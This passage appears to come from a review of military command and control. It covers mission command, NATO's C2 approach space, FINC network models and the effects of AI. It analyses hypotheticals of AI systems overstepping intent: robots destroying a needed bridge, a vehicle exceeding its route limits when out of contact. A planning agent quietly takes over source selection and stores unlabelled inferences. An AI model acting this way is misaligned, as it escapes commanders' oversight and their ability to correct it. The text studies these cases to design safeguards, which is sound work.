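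Matei and Reed defend sending so little down the chain of command by citing research suggesting that more information improves decisions only up to a point, then makes them worse. A captain under fire can't read forty reports. But American doctrine calls for information to reach the lowest possible level, because subordinates need it to judge when the plan no longer fits. If the battalion's critical question was about traffic on the river road, the software might filter out information about the farm track, and the captain, though free to decide, wouldn't know a decision was needed. The proposal would be safer if the captain could also search the unfiltered data, at least while the network is up.

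Matei and Reed acknowledge the danger of micromanagement and say they want AI to sustain decentralised initiative, but their evidence doesn't show that it would. They report a simulation at the US Military Academy in which AI decision aids cut the time between detecting a target and firing on it from 11.0 minutes to 7.7. A headquarters that made every decision itself could achieve the same 30% reduction. They also propose measuring the amount of incoming data, the delay in processing it, the length of the decision cycle and users' trust in the output. None of these measures records who decided. The trust measure is especially ambiguous because it tracks how often commanders adopt the system's recommendations. A captain who adopts nearly all of them might be using initiative with the help of good advice, or might have stopped using initiative.

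The Defence Horizon Journal article describes centralisation and decentralisation as the ends of a continuum. Commanders would centralise to coordinate a large operation, then delegate again as the fighting became less predictable. This is sensible advice, but it predicts little because both centralisation and delegation are consistent with it. It also relies on senior commanders to give authority back even though they are the ones who can see the whole battlefield. According to the article, Western forces should do this well because of their tradition of delegation, but that tradition is weak evidence given the gap between doctrine and practice.

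An experiment could test the two arguments separately. An army could run the same exercise with many battalions, randomly choosing which brigade headquarters receive an AI picture of the battlefield and which companies receive AI on their own equipment, so that some battalions have both and some have neither. Observers would record which echelon made each decision, how often companies asked for permission, and how often headquarters dictated a method. The army would then cut communications without warning. If AI at headquarters leads to micromanagement, the brigades that have it should dictate methods more often, and their companies should cope worse after the cut. If AI in the companies supports initiative, the companies that have it should depart from the plan more often while still serving the commander's intent, and should cope better when cut off.

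Without such results, the micromanagement argument looks stronger wherever communications are good. Jamming forces commanders to delegate, but they will mostly train on working networks. A brigade could spend years getting used to directing companies through a screen, then lose its network to jamming on the first night of a war.

### Giving an intent to a machine

In *Humanity's Last Order*, Lacey (2026) predicts that AI will entirely control the decisive early engagements of wars after 2030, and that any force that keeps humans in the loop will lose. The prediction depends on AI coming to match people at every cognitive task. If Lacey is right, human commanders will have to put anything they want to decide about those engagements into the intent they give beforehand.

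In a 2020 assessment for the Association of the United States Army, Robert Bunker examined which principles of mission command could apply to armed robots. Hepworth and colleagues revised his conclusions in 2026.

| Principle | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues | Their reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No | A commander can have confidence in a machine, but it can't trust the commander |
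| Shared understanding | Yes and no | Yes, as "functional confidence" | It can hold a working model of the mission and its limits |
| Commander's intent | Yes and no | Yes | The intent supplies objectives and constraints for its planning |
| Mission orders | Yes and no | Yes | Such orders state the result and leave the method open |
| Disciplined initiative | Yes and no | Yes, within set bounds | It can work out actions that nobody programmed for that event |
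| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes | It can calculate and compare risks |

They base the new verdicts on advances in AI and on a fictional story. In the story, a soldier is badly wounded, and enemy air defences rule out a helicopter. The commander orders an uncrewed ground vehicle to take the soldier to surgery, and it offers three routes. The commander picks the partly covered route and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. It must report back if its exposure to detection rises too far, or if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7%. The vehicle sends a message, detects that the message wasn't delivered, and takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour once the message arrives, and the soldier reaches the hospital alive.

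A good human driver would probably have done the same, so the story shows clearly what mission command with a machine would look like. It isn't evidence that a real machine would act this way, because the writers decided how the vehicle behaved. The verdict on shared understanding is particularly weak, because Hepworth and colleagues themselves say that researchers have measured such understanding only on the human side and have not defined it for machines.

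Their larger aim is to replace "meaningful human control", a term from the diplomatic debate on autonomous weapons, with "meaningful human command". They take control to mean that a person directly oversees a system and can intervene. Under command, a person would give the system an intent and limits, and the system would then act alone within bounds that testers have already certified. They argue that control needs a continuous link, which an enemy can jam or attack, and that waiting for a human loses the speed that makes armies want autonomy. They also point out that armies already assign responsibility through command, not constant supervision.

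The argument about communications is the strongest. In the story, a rule requiring human approval for every deviation would have left the soldier bleeding beside a fallen tree. The argument from responsibility is less convincing. A battalion commander can leave a captain unsupervised partly because the captain is also answerable for what happens. A vehicle isn't answerable, even if it has the "equivalent of a rank" that Hepworth and colleagues foresee as a symbol of what it is fit to do. A commander who delegates to it therefore keeps all of the responsibility while knowing less about what is happening.

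### Following the words and defeating the purpose

Suppose the battalion commander gives the order by intent to a group of armed ground robots instead of the company. The radios fail at 3 a.m. as before. The robots' software calculates that the enemy column has to cross a small bridge, and the robots blow it up. No reserves reach the crossing site, and the robots stay west of the canal. At 8 a.m. the first brigade is safely across the river. The corps was crossing to advance, but its tanks can't leave the bank because the robots destroyed the only bridge strong enough to carry them.

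The robots did not violate the order. Most captains would have spared the bridge, or at least hesitated, because they know that a corps crosses a river to keep advancing. Boyd thought the secret of the German system lay in "what's unstated", meaning everything that officers with the same training could leave out of their orders. A machine has to supply that background itself, or the commander has to write it down. The commander could forbid the robots to destroy bridges, mine the road or flood the fields, but an order that listed every such act would become a detailed order again.

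The Defence Horizon Journal article points out that people misread each other's intentions too. A capable language model, given the whole corps order, could quite possibly infer that the bridge mattered. American doctrine already calls for subordinates to understand the intent two echelons up, and a machine would need that understanding at least as much. It is harder to know in advance which gaps a system will fill correctly. A commander learns this about a captain over years, but a machine's ordinary behaviour can mislead. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that always follows the platoon sergeant. Soldiers think it has bonded with the sergeant, but a quirk in its training makes it favour a familiar signal.

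Asking the system to explain its plan before it leaves, as Grant asked Sherman, would help. If the plan included blowing up the bridge, the commander could forbid it. This check can't cover plans that the system makes after the radios fail, so the commander also needs to specify in the order which limits still hold when the system can't reach anyone. The philosopher Kate Devitt, who introduced the term "meaningful human command" in 2023, proposed similar "advance control directives", which set out beforehand what a system may do in a range of situations, much as a patient's advance directive guides doctors.

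One reasonable rule would let a machine that has lost contact exceed limits on time or route, but not do anything irreversible unless the order expressly allows it. The evacuation vehicle could take its detour. The robots at the river could fire on the column if the order allowed it, but they would have to leave the bridge standing, even if some enemy vehicles got across.

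## Comparing command structures by decision rights, interaction and information

Mission command and detailed command differ in who decides how to carry out a task, but two battalions that delegate equally can still work very differently. In one, a captain who finds the road flooded can call the neighbouring company and look at its drone video. In the other, the captain has the same freedom to act but talks only to the battalion and sees only what it sends. The C2 approach space captures such differences because it compares organisations by interaction and information as well as by decision rights.

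A working group in the Pentagon's C2 research programme introduced the model in 2004, and SAS-050, a NATO research group, adopted it. Alberts and Hayes belonged to SAS-050 and drew on its work in their 2006 book. In their view, a hierarchy under one commander is just one of many approaches, different approaches suit different purposes, and parts of the same force may use different approaches at the same time.

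### The three dimensions

The allocation of decision rights ranges from one person deciding everything to everyone in the organisation being allowed to decide. Patterns of interaction range from orders and reports moving only up and down a fixed chain to free contact between any two members. The distribution of information ranges from strict need-to-know to a picture that everyone shares. If each dimension is one axis of a cube, the most centralised organisations sit near one corner and the most networked sit near the opposite corner, which researchers call the edge.

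An artillery brigade firing a barrage before a river crossing belongs near the centralised corner. Its headquarters sets every target and firing time. Batteries talk to their battalions but rarely to each other, and each receives only its own list of targets. A dozen small reconnaissance teams hunting for missile launchers across a desert might belong near the edge. Any team leader may follow a track or call for aircraft, all the teams share one radio channel, and they all see and update the same map.

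An organisation can also lie off the diagonal between these two corners. If the artillery brigade gave every battery the desert teams' map but kept all the decisions, it would score high on information and low on decision rights. NATO's *C2 Agility*, the final report of a later research group, SAS-085, treats the three dimensions as logically independent but closely linked in practice. People who hold a decision right need certain contacts and information to use it well. Otherwise, they may decide without knowing something that a colleague knows.

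### Five ways for organisations to work together

Another NATO group, SAS-065, applied the model to coalitions and produced the NATO C2 maturity model. Here the decision-rights axis measures how much decision-making authority the participants hand over to the group. Each participant may still run its own people as strictly as it likes. An imaginary earthquake can illustrate the model's five approaches. An army brigade, a foreign navy with helicopters and a medical charity all arrive in a ruined port city.

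In conflicted C2, the army and the charity don't deal with each other at all. They send convoys from opposite ends of the only open road, and the convoys block each other. *Description of Maturity Levels for NNEC C2*, an early paper on the model, says conflicted C2 may still be acceptable in the first stage of disaster relief, when setting up anything better would take too long.

In de-conflicted C2, organisations avoid interfering with each other by working in separate areas. In a flooded city, for example, the army might take the area north of the river, a charity the south and the navy the harbour. This needs little communication and works well while the situation is stable and easy to divide. But the boundaries are slow to change, and someone trapped on a bridge between two zones may wait a long time for help.

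In coordinated C2, the participants keep separate plans but link them. For example, an army might clear a road by noon so that a charity's ambulances can use it at one. Each link can produce a better result than either party would achieve alone, but planning may take longer as the number of links grows.

Collaborative C2 replaces the linked plans with one shared plan, from which each participant derives its own. Participants also share resources, so a navy helicopter might carry the charity's surgeons. They can plan in parallel, which may save time, but they depend on each other, and the surgeons would be stranded if the navy left.

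In edge C2, the participants understand the situation and their common purpose well enough to coordinate without waiting for a joint decision. A helicopter crew sees a new report of a collapsed school on the shared map and diverts there. An army engineer sees the diversion and sends a crane. This approach requires the most trust and the best communications, and it is meant for situations that are complex and changing fast.

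Real coalitions rarely fit one category throughout. The army and navy in this example might collaborate closely with each other but only avoid interfering with the charity. SAS-065 found such mixtures to be normal in its case studies.

### Changing approach when it no longer fits

The early paper called the highest level "Agile" because an organisation at that level could use any of the approaches and pick the right one. NATO later separated the two ideas, using "Edge" for an approach and "C2 agility" for the ability to succeed across many circumstances, partly by changing approach.

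To change its approach, an organisation must recognise that the current one no longer fits, know which would fit better, and make the change in time. Suppose an aftershock flattens the southern half of the city. The army's bulldozers are all in the north, and the boundary that prevented confusion on the first day now keeps them from people who need help. If nobody sees that the boundary is the problem, the charity may ask its donors for more bulldozers instead.

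The participants also need to know how they work together in practice, which may differ from what they agreed. NATO calls this self-monitoring. Participants in the relief effort might think it is collaborative because they hold a planning meeting every morning, even though the charity stopped attending last week.

Switching from one command approach to another takes time, which can affect which one to choose at the outset. If moving from linked plans to a shared plan would take a week, it may be worth starting with a shared plan before the situation requires one. NATO still advises against always using the most networked approach, because it can require more messages than the network or the staff can handle.

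### What the simulations found

SAS-085 tested these ideas. Its chair, David Alberts, had co-written the 2006 book. Researchers from five countries ran six experiments on four simulation platforms, with software in place of people.

Three experiments used versions of ELICIT, an American platform in which participants piece together the who, what, where and when of a terrorist attack from scattered facts. Canada's IMAGE simulated soldiers, government departments and aid organisations trying to stabilise a failing state. Britain's WISE simulated a brigade clearing insurgents from a city, and Italy's PANOPEA simulated warships and helicopters protecting merchant ships from pirates off the Horn of Africa. The researchers varied the conditions, for example by damaging networks, adding rebels or feeding in misleading information. NATO counted 231 resulting combinations of mission and circumstances.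 Each approach's agility score, from 0 to 1, was its average success across the circumstances in its experiment.

The experiments measured the three dimensions differently. ELICIT measured decision rights as the share of individuals who held any, and information as the average share of the facts that each individual received. WISE used network-analysis measures, such as how heavily communication depended on a few central positions. PANOPEA measured decision rights by the information that ships and helicopters gathered directly, which looks more like a measure of information. NATO saw this variety as a strength because a result that holds across different measures should apply more widely, but the variety also makes it harder to interpret a score for decision rights.

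The group tested eight hypotheses in the simulations and considered seven of them supported.

| Hypothesis | Supported, according to NATO? | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| The five approaches occupy distinct regions of the space | Yes | Clear differences overall, with some overlap on interaction and information |
| No single approach is always the most appropriate | Yes | The most networked approach was not the choice in 35.3% or 5.0% of circumstances, depending on the treatment of ties |
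| More networked approaches suit harder circumstances | Yes | Researchers judged this by looking at maps of the results |
| More networked approaches are more agile | Yes | Average scores rose from 0.09 for conflicted to 0.59 for edge |
| Higher values on each dimension go with more agility | Mostly | Only decision rights had a clear separate effect (p = 0.01) |
| More networked approaches keep their intended position better under stress | No | No significant difference (p = 0.54) |
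| Balanced approaches, near the diagonal, do better | Yes, in one experiment | 82% of maximum effectiveness, against 36% for unbalanced ones |
| Being able to switch approaches beats always using the most agile one | Yes, weakly | An average gain of 0.3% |

The most striking result is that agility rose little with the early steps toward more networked approaches and much more with the later ones. De-conflicted C2 averaged 0.14, coordinated 0.20 and collaborative 0.39. Every experiment showed the same general pattern, but two features of the design may have exaggerated it. The simulations did not account for the extra training and equipment that the networked approaches need. One of the ELICIT experiments also applied a different test of success to each approach. Under conflicted C2, every team leader had to solve the problem, while under edge C2, a plurality of individuals had to be right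 on each part of it.

The finding that the approaches occupy distinct regions also results partly from the design. Researchers set the decision rights at the start of each run and nothing during the run could change them, so the differences on that dimension largely show that the programmers followed the model.

### Is any approach always best?

The most important hypothesis is that no single approach is always best. If one were, a force that had found it would have little reason to learn others. The researchers tested this hypothesis using five of the experiments, examining how often the most networked approach available was not the best choice.

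The answer depended on the rule for breaking ties between approaches that performed equally well. If the most networked approach won ties, another approach was better in only 5.0% of circumstances on average, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.119). If the least networked approach won ties, the figure rose to 35.3% (p < 0.05), ranging from zero in WISE to 75% in PANOPEA. NATO accepted the hypothesis based on the second figure.

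The 35.3% shows that a simpler approach often does just as well. It would be the better choice if it were also cheaper or quicker to set up, which is plausible, but the simulations didn't measure that. The 5.0% is more relevant to whether the most networked approach ever does worse, but the evidence on that is limited. The 5.0% came entirely from two versions of ELICIT, where the most networked approach did worse in 18.5% and 6.5% of circumstances. IMAGE and PANOPEA recorded only success or failure, so they couldn't show which of two successful approaches had done better. WISE compared only two approaches. With just five experiments, the test could also easily have missed a real effect.

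The value of switching is less certain. The researchers calculated how well a force would do if it always had the best available approach for the circumstances, with no delay or penalty for switching, but no simulation changed approach during a run. This ideal force did only 0.3% better on average than one that stuck to its most networked approach. The difference was statistically significant, but NATO concedes that it may not matter in practice.

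NATO's main explanation is that the circumstances were too alike. Many were milder or harsher versions of the same problem, and an approach that copes with a badly damaged network will probably cope with a slightly damaged one. This is reasonable, and accounting for the drawbacks of networking would also have strengthened the case for switching approaches. But the simulations still provide very little evidence for the ability the study set out to promote.

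### The case studies

SAS-085 also examined real events, including the genocide in Rwanda, cyberattacks on Estonia and Georgia, earthquakes at Garda and in Haiti, the Munich and Vancouver Olympics, and operations in Helmand. These cases have the realism that the simulations lack. Analysts divided each event into phases and judged which approach the participants used, whether they changed it, and which one the situation required.

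For Rwanda, one analyst used ten of more than twenty documents to assess dealings between the UN force's headquarters, under Brigadier General Dallaire, and the UN's peacekeeping department. The analyst classed the relationship as collaborative in all four phases, with a move towards an edge approach when mass killing began in April 1994. The two organisations had recognised that they needed to change, but the documents did not show which approach the situation required.

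On this account, the relationship adapted, but the mission still failed to stop the genocide. The Security Council cut the force to 270 troops and limited it to monitoring, and member states were slow to send the reinforcements that the Council later authorised. A better approach to C2 could hardly have made up for these constraints. NATO accepts that factors other than C2 influence outcomes, but this case shows how large their influence can be.

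SAS-065's earlier case studies had supported networking more strongly. They attributed failures to groups' inability to adopt a more networked approach, often because the members didn't trust each other or their systems didn't work together. But analysts in such studies already know the outcome, so they may call an approach inappropriate because the operation failed, and then use the inappropriate approach to explain the failure.

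Organisations that share information and decisions widely seem to cope with more kinds of problems, but simpler arrangements are often good enough. How much a force gains by learning to switch between these arrangements remains unclear. The evidence therefore supports a more modest recommendation than NATO's conclusion that its members should pursue C2 agility "with some urgency".

### How AI agents could shift all three dimensions

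SAS-085 left open how to combine human forces with large numbers of software agents. Richard and colleagues address part of that question, arguing that introducing AI agents simultaneously changes an organisation's decision rights, interaction and information, often without anyone having decided to reorganise it.

In one of their scenarios, an agent helps a headquarters plan a campaign over an extended period. For example, a corps might ask such an agent for ways to capture a port within ten days.

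On the first night the agent reads satellite images and supply reports. It skips the engineers' road survey, which is two weeks old and contains the only warning that the southern road can't carry tanks. The head of the intelligence section is still responsible for deciding which reports go into a plan, but the agent now does most of that work.

The agent then delegates supply, air strikes and intelligence collection to three subagents. The supply subagent assumes that a brigade will advance along the southern road. The strike subagent proposes destroying a bridge on the same road on the third day. Either answer could be sensible alone, and the conflict appears only when someone compares them. Supply and operations officers might have noticed it while planning together, but the agent now handles that exchange. Richard and colleagues point out that removing such conversations also removes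 the checking that took place in them.

If a port's radios go quiet overnight, an AI agent might infer that half the garrison has left and store that inference alongside the night's reports. The next shift inherits far more information than a tired officer could pass on in a ten-minute briefing. But unless the agent labels its inferences, the officers can't tell that no one saw the troops leave.

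The headquarters has moved in the approach space, but the direction depends on whether the agents count as members. NATO's definition of an "entity" includes systems as well as people. If the agents count, the headquarters has moved towards the edge, because more members make choices and exchange information. If only the officers count, it has moved away from the edge on decision rights and interaction, because fewer people choose what goes into the plan and they talk to each other less. Counting only the officers makes more sense for questions of accountability.

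NATO distinguishes between an organisation's intended and actual position. The intended position of the corps headquarters is the same, since the head of intelligence still has the right to choose the sources and nobody has formally given the agent a decision right. Its actual position has changed because the agent chooses the sources in practice. SAS-085's simulations could not have revealed this change because they held decision rights fixed.

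The drift could also unbalance the headquarters, because the commander would keep the right to approve the plan while the staff would lose some of the knowledge and conversations that used to inform that approval. Unbalanced arrangements did badly in ELICIT, but one simulated puzzle about a terrorist attack is weak evidence about a corps headquarters.

Richard and colleagues reasoned mainly from the properties of agents and acknowledge that they ran no empirical tests. Their claim that the shift often happens without a decision is plausible, because a headquarters that installs a planning tool may see it as new software and find no reason to revise anyone's duties. But the claim is a prediction, and a headquarters could prove it wrong by making the decision openly. The corps could list the sources the agent must always consult, require each subagent to state its assumptions, and have the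 agent mark what it has inferred. It might also decide to let the agent choose most of the sources, which could be sensible for a small staff with thousands of reports to read.

Such rules would need checking against practice, much as the relief workers needed to notice who had stopped attending their meetings. If the head of intelligence hasn't changed the agent's choice of sources for a month, the agent may have chosen well every time, or the head of intelligence may have stopped reviewing those choices.

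## Command structures modelled as networks

The C2 approach space compares headquarters by who decides, who talks to whom and who knows what, but it does not measure the time between sighting a target and striking it. Network models do this by representing a force as a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by links, and assigning a delay to each link. An analyst can then add up the delays between a drone and a gun and see how the total changes if a headquarters closes or a new radio link opens.

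Modelling command structures as networks comes from social network analysis, which explains an organisation's workings more by the connections between its members than by their individual qualities. *Applying the FINC (Force, Intelligence, Networking and C2) Methodology* (Dekker, 2002) describes a version that Australian defence scientists used to compare command structures cheaply before paying for exercises. In this version, force nodes perform tasks, intelligence nodes collect information, C2 nodes make decisions, and network links carry messages between them.

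In the river crossing, the drone is an intelligence node, the battalion headquarters is a C2 node, and the battery is a force node. If the drone's report takes two minutes to arrive, the headquarters takes three minutes to deal with it, and the order takes one minute to reach the battery, the path has a delay of six minutes. If the target is near the hospital, the path also runs through the division, which adds two links and another headquarters.

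The delay on a link is meant to cover the time until the recipient understands the message, which can take several exchanges. Dekker estimates it by multiplying the actual delay by a misunderstanding factor and dividing by the amount of information in each transmission. The factor is normally 1, but higher between different services or nations. Where this formula can't be applied, Dekker's rule of thumb is that a major new means of communication halves the delay and a minor improvement cuts it by 10%. The rule is based on SCUDHunt, a game by the American research organisation CNA in which people search a 5 by 5 grid for three hidden missile launchers. Players did 79% better with either a chat facility or a shared display, and only a further 7% better with both. Results from this game are rather weak evidence for delays in a real headquarters.

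### Three coefficients

FINC summarises the graph in three numbers. Let d(x, y) be the total delay along the quickest path from x to y, including time spent in headquarters.

- **Information flow coefficient:** the average of d(s, f) over every intelligence source s and force f that operate in overlapping areas. It measures how quickly the force can act on what it learns, so lower is better.
- **Coordination coefficient:** the average of d(f, g) over every pair of forces f and g. It measures how quickly forces can align their actions, and lower is again better.
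- **Intelligence coefficient:** the sum, over every force and every kind of information, of area covered × quality of the source ÷ d(s, f). Where two sources give the same kind of information about the same ground, only the better one counts. Higher is better.

Dekker illustrates them with two brigades, each with a scout unit, and aircraft and intelligence sources that cover the whole theatre. All units are arbitrary.

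| Information flow | Number of flows | Delay | Quality of source | Quality ÷ delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scout unit to its own brigade | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Theatre intelligence to a brigade | 2 | 7 | 0.2 | 0.029 |
| Scout unit to the aircraft | 2 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Theatre intelligence to the aircraft | 1 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.067 |

The seven delays add up to 35, so the information flow coefficient is 5. Without the direct links between the scouts and the aircraft, it would rise to 5.86. The delay between any two of the three forces is 7, which makes the coordination coefficient 7.

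For the intelligence coefficient, Dekker measures area by the square of the radius, leaving out π. Each brigade has a radius of 100 and gets its best information from its scouts, which gives 100² × 0.125 = 1,250. The aircraft have a radius of 400, and theatre intelligence covers that whole area, which gives about 10,700. The scouts add about 700 by providing better information on two small patches. The total is about 13,800, of which the aircraft contribute four-fifths because they cover so much ground. A planner who cared mainly about the brigades would do better to look at each brigade's 1,250 separately.

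Dividing quality by delay is a simple way to represent information going stale, and Dekker calls it "somewhat crude". The position of a moving truck may be worthless after an hour, while the position of a bridge is as useful then as it was after a minute.

AI could alter several parts of such a graph. A better classifier raises a source's quality, and software that sorts reports reduces the delay in a headquarters. But an AI agent that chooses its own sources, as Richard and colleagues describe, also helps determine which links carry information.

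### The missile hunt

Dekker first tested FINC in January 2002 on a simulated missile hunt. The study compared command structures at different tempos (how quickly the targets moved) and with sensors of different quality.

Some structures were centralised and others network-centric. A network-centric force lets units share information directly and, in its fullest form, negotiate tasks with each other.

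The tempo accounted for 61% of the variation in performance and the FINC coefficients for another 33%. No structure was best throughout.

| Tempo | Poor sensors | Fair to good sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Quick access to information and sharing it mattered most | The centralised structure did best |
| Moderate | Quick access to information and sharing it mattered most | The network-centric structure did best |
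| Fast | Quick access to information mattered most | Quick access to information mattered most |

When targets move slowly, one headquarters has time to compare all the reports and avoid sending two units to the same target. At a fast tempo, the target may be gone before the headquarters finishes. Poor sensors probably make sharing reports more valuable because one unit's report can correct another's.

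### Where centralised and distributed command break even

In an invented example of the trade-off, four squadrons try to destroy four launch sites hidden in a 4 by 4 grid. Each site moves with probability p in each time step, so a high p means a fast tempo. Under centralised command, one headquarters collects all the reports and assigns the targets, and strikes arrive five steps after the observation. Under distributed command, each squadron watches one column of the grid and strikes what it finds there three steps later. The sensors are perfect, each squadron strikes once, and a site that moves before the strike always escapes.

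A site stays put for one step with probability 1 − p, and for five steps with probability (1 − p)⁵. The centralised headquarters sends one squadron to each of the four sites, so it destroys 4(1 − p)⁵ sites on average.

A distributed squadron can hit only one site in its own column. Some columns contain two or more sites, and others have none. The chance that a given column is empty is the number of ways to place four sites in the other 12 squares, divided by the number of ways to place them in all 16, or 495 ÷ 1,820 = 0.272. On average, 4 × (1 − 0.272) = 2.91 columns contain a site, and the squadrons destroy 2.91(1 − p)³ sites.

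The two structures do equally well when (1 − p)² = 2.91 ÷ 4, or p is about 0.15. Centralised command does better if sites move less often than that. At p = 0.05, it destroys 3.1 sites on average, against 2.5 for distributed command. At p = 0.3, distributed command destroys more, with an average of 1.0 against 0.7.

Now suppose that AI speeds up one or both structures without making them less accurate.

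| Change | Centralised delay | Distributed delay | Centralised command is better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 | 3 | p is below 0.15 |
| Two steps removed from both | 3 | 1 | p is below 0.15 |
| Both delays halved | 2.5 | 1.5 | p is below 0.27 |
| Two steps removed from centralised only | 3 | 3 | p is anything below 1 |
| Two steps removed from distributed only | 5 | 1 | p is below 0.08 |

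At p = 0.1, removing two steps of delay from both structures raises the centralised average from 2.4 sites to 2.9 and the distributed average from 2.1 to 2.6. The crossover stays where it was, because it depends only on the difference between the two delays. Halving both delays moves the crossover, because the difference shrinks from two steps to one. If AI removes two steps from the centralised structure alone, the delays become equal, and the centralised structure has the higher average at every tempo below p = 1 because it allocates better.

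When AI makes command faster, whether decisions should move up or down the chain depends partly on where it saves time. Software that combines reports at headquarters favours centralisation, while software on a squadron's own aircraft favours delegation.

Accuracy also matters. If the faster headquarters saves its two steps by skipping a check, and as a result sends a quarter of its strikes to the wrong square, its average falls to 3(1 − p)³ and it loses nearly all its advantage over 2.91(1 − p)³.

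### Waiting for the slowest sensor

The squadron example treats delay as a fixed number of steps. In practice, some of the delay comes from the rules for acting on information. *Decision Age* (Monzon Baeza, 2026) studies automatic alarms that need several sensors to agree. Such an alarm has to wait for the slowest sensor its rule requires, so the evidence can be old even when most sensors are up to date.

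For n identical sensors, of which any k must report, the average age of the evidence is d + P × k ÷ (n + 1), where d is the delay in processing and sending an observation and P is the time between observations. If six sensors each look every ten seconds and have a one-second delay, the evidence is 2.4 seconds old on average when one report is enough and 9.6 seconds old when all six must report. A network twice as fast would save half a second in either case.

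Monzon Baeza applied the idea to a simulated port with a radar, ship transponders, two cameras, a drone and underwater microphones. With a fast patrol boat approaching, evidence could be no more than about 6.5 seconds old. A rule that required any four of the six sources always met this limit. Requiring five broke it 14% of the time and requiring all six broke it 62%, even though the sensors and links stayed the same.

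Under the five-source rule, the average age was 4.2 seconds. The gaps between observations contributed 45% of this, the corroboration rule 42% and the chain that carries the observations 13%. An AI system that only sped up that chain would therefore make little difference to this port. It would help more in a force with bad communications, because the chain's share rose to 48% when the delays were ten times longer.

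Adding sensors makes automatic decisions older only if the rule requires the added sensors as well, a condition the paper's abstract omits. By the same formula, if any two reports are enough, going from three identical sensors to six makes the evidence fresher. Spare sensors can also be more valuable than their normal contribution suggests. The port's two cameras together set the age of only about 2% of decisions, but losing the daylight camera raised the average age from 4.2 seconds to 7.1, because the five-source rule then needed every remaining source, including the slow ones.

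The FINC intelligence coefficient always rises when a force adds a new kind of information, even if waiting for that information delays a strike. Commanders often want a second source before they approve a strike because it reduces false alarms, but the wait gives the target longer to move.

### A task that needs a hierarchy

Dekker acknowledged that the missile hunt was too simple to be a fair test of hierarchies. The force was small enough for one headquarters to run, so there was little to gain from dividing the problem among several echelons. Conditions also didn't change in ways that would have forced a central planner to revise the plan, and network quality stayed the same. Land forces face larger problems, which is partly why they have battalions and brigades.

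A second simulation therefore used a brigade of 16 companies in four battalions. The companies searched a 12 by 12 grid, divided by random walls, for five targets that might be enemy forces or people in need of rescue. Each target needed a different number of companies, from one to five. Dekker compared four arrangements under three search plans and seven communication delays, running each combination 1,000 times.

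| Arrangement | How information and orders travel | Average time to search and move, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Command hierarchy | Reports go up, orders come down | 71.9 |
| Situation awareness hierarchy | Headquarters also tell subordinates what others have found and searched | 65.3 |
| Situation awareness networking | Nearby units tell each other directly, but orders still come down | 54.8 |
| Command networking | Nearby units share information, and the first company at a target can take control of its neighbours | 56.0 |

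Sharing information sideways saved a lot of time, because a company's report could reach its neighbour in one message instead of two or four. Letting companies also give each other orders made the result slightly worse overall, because it produced conflicting orders. It helped a little only when intelligence was good and communications were very slow. This qualifies the case for networked command, because the brigade did best when information travelled freely and authority stayed in a hierarchy.

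The square root of the intelligence coefficient accounted for 95% of the variation in performance in these results, where Dekker defined performance as 100 divided by the time taken. With the shortest communication delay and a search by quadrants, the fitted equation gives 55 steps for the command hierarchy and 38 for situation awareness networking, compared with 56.5 and 35.4 in the simulation.

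But the 95% is weaker evidence than it seems, because Dekker fitted the equation to the same runs it was meant to predict and chose the estimates behind the coefficient while knowing how the simulation worked. Other reasonable estimates lowered the figure to between 86% and 94%. Communication delay alone accounted for 76% of the variation in search time, so much of the success came from the unsurprising fact that slow messages slow a search. The coefficient also gives the last two arrangements in the table the same score, because it measures how information travels, not who may give orders.

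Dekker also tried the method on twelve battles of the American Civil War. Dekker scored each side on what it knew, such as the size and plans of the opposing force, and on sources of delay, such as lost orders or a general out of touch with subordinates. At Chattanooga in 1863, Grant's army scored 5 for intelligence and 1 for delay, while the Confederates scored 5 and 2. The ratio between the two sides' coefficients accounted for 55% of the variation in their relative casualties, while the relative size of the armies had no correlation with casualties.

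This is weak support, because the estimates were, in Dekker's words, "extremely crude and subjective", and anyone who scores Burnside's army at Fredericksburg already knows that it lost more than twice as many men as Lee's. In a more convincing test, historians would score each side from documents written before the battle, without knowing which battle it was. In *C4ISR, the FINC Methodology, and Operations in Urban Terrain* (2005), Dekker later applied the coefficient to the 1993 fighting in Mogadishu to evaluate possible improvements to the American command arrangements.

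### When extra links slow agreement

Dekker (2013), in *Self-Synchronisation in C2 Networks*, examined how quickly units reach agreement without orders from above. In the simulations, 120 networked software agents moved through an abstract space, each gradually matching its direction to that of its neighbours. The agents aligned sooner when fewer links separated them on average. This average was the best predictor of alignment time, accounting for 77% of the variation across 65 networks.

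One network was an exception. Its agents formed six groups of 20, with every member of a group connected to every other but few links between groups, and they took 1,078 steps to align. When Dekker removed most of the links inside the groups, the agents took only 754 steps, even though the average distance between them had grown. The tightly connected groups had quickly agreed internally but were then slow to adjust to each other.

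An army, a navy and an air force could have the same trouble if each improves its own network and neglects the connections between them. AI planning tools that support only one service might make it worse by letting each service settle on a detailed plan before hearing from the others. The agents are a very abstract stand-in for staff officers, so the model gives a reason to test for the effect in joint exercises but doesn't show that it occurs there. Dekker suggests either prioritising links between the components or agreeing on a plan that divides the work so that the components need little coordination.

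Extra links also protect against losses. *C2 and the Kuramoto Model* (Dekker, 2017) describes a combat simulation in which eight armoured vehicles, supported by eight artillery units, tried to cross ground held by 40 enemy units. An average of 4.42 vehicles got across when the loss of a single unit could split the rest of the network in two, as it can in a strict hierarchy. The average was 5.46 when at least three independent paths joined every pair of units. A chain of command has to be a tree if each unit is to have one superior, but the communications network that serves it can have extra links.

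### Mapping procedures in real organisations

Analysts also apply social network analysis to existing organisations and procedures. *Measuring Dimensions of Command and Control Using Social Network Analysis* (2009) derives a measure for each axis of NATO's approach space, so that researchers can plot an organisation's actual position and track it over time. In *Vulnerability Assessment on Adversarial Organization*, Moon, Carley and Levis combine network analysis with a model of command structure to look for weak points in an opponent's organisation.

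*Evaluation of Joint Fires Management Process in Long Range Fires*, a 2017 study by Au and Lo for the Australian Defence Force, used such an analysis to compare two ways of clearing airspace for long-range missiles. These missiles can hit targets 300 kilometres away and fly through airspace that friendly aircraft use, so somebody has to clear it before a launch. Either the air force's central operations centre gives clearance, or it delegates the decision to a smaller air support centre in the joint task force. Experts at a workshop listed every message and decision for targets in three areas.

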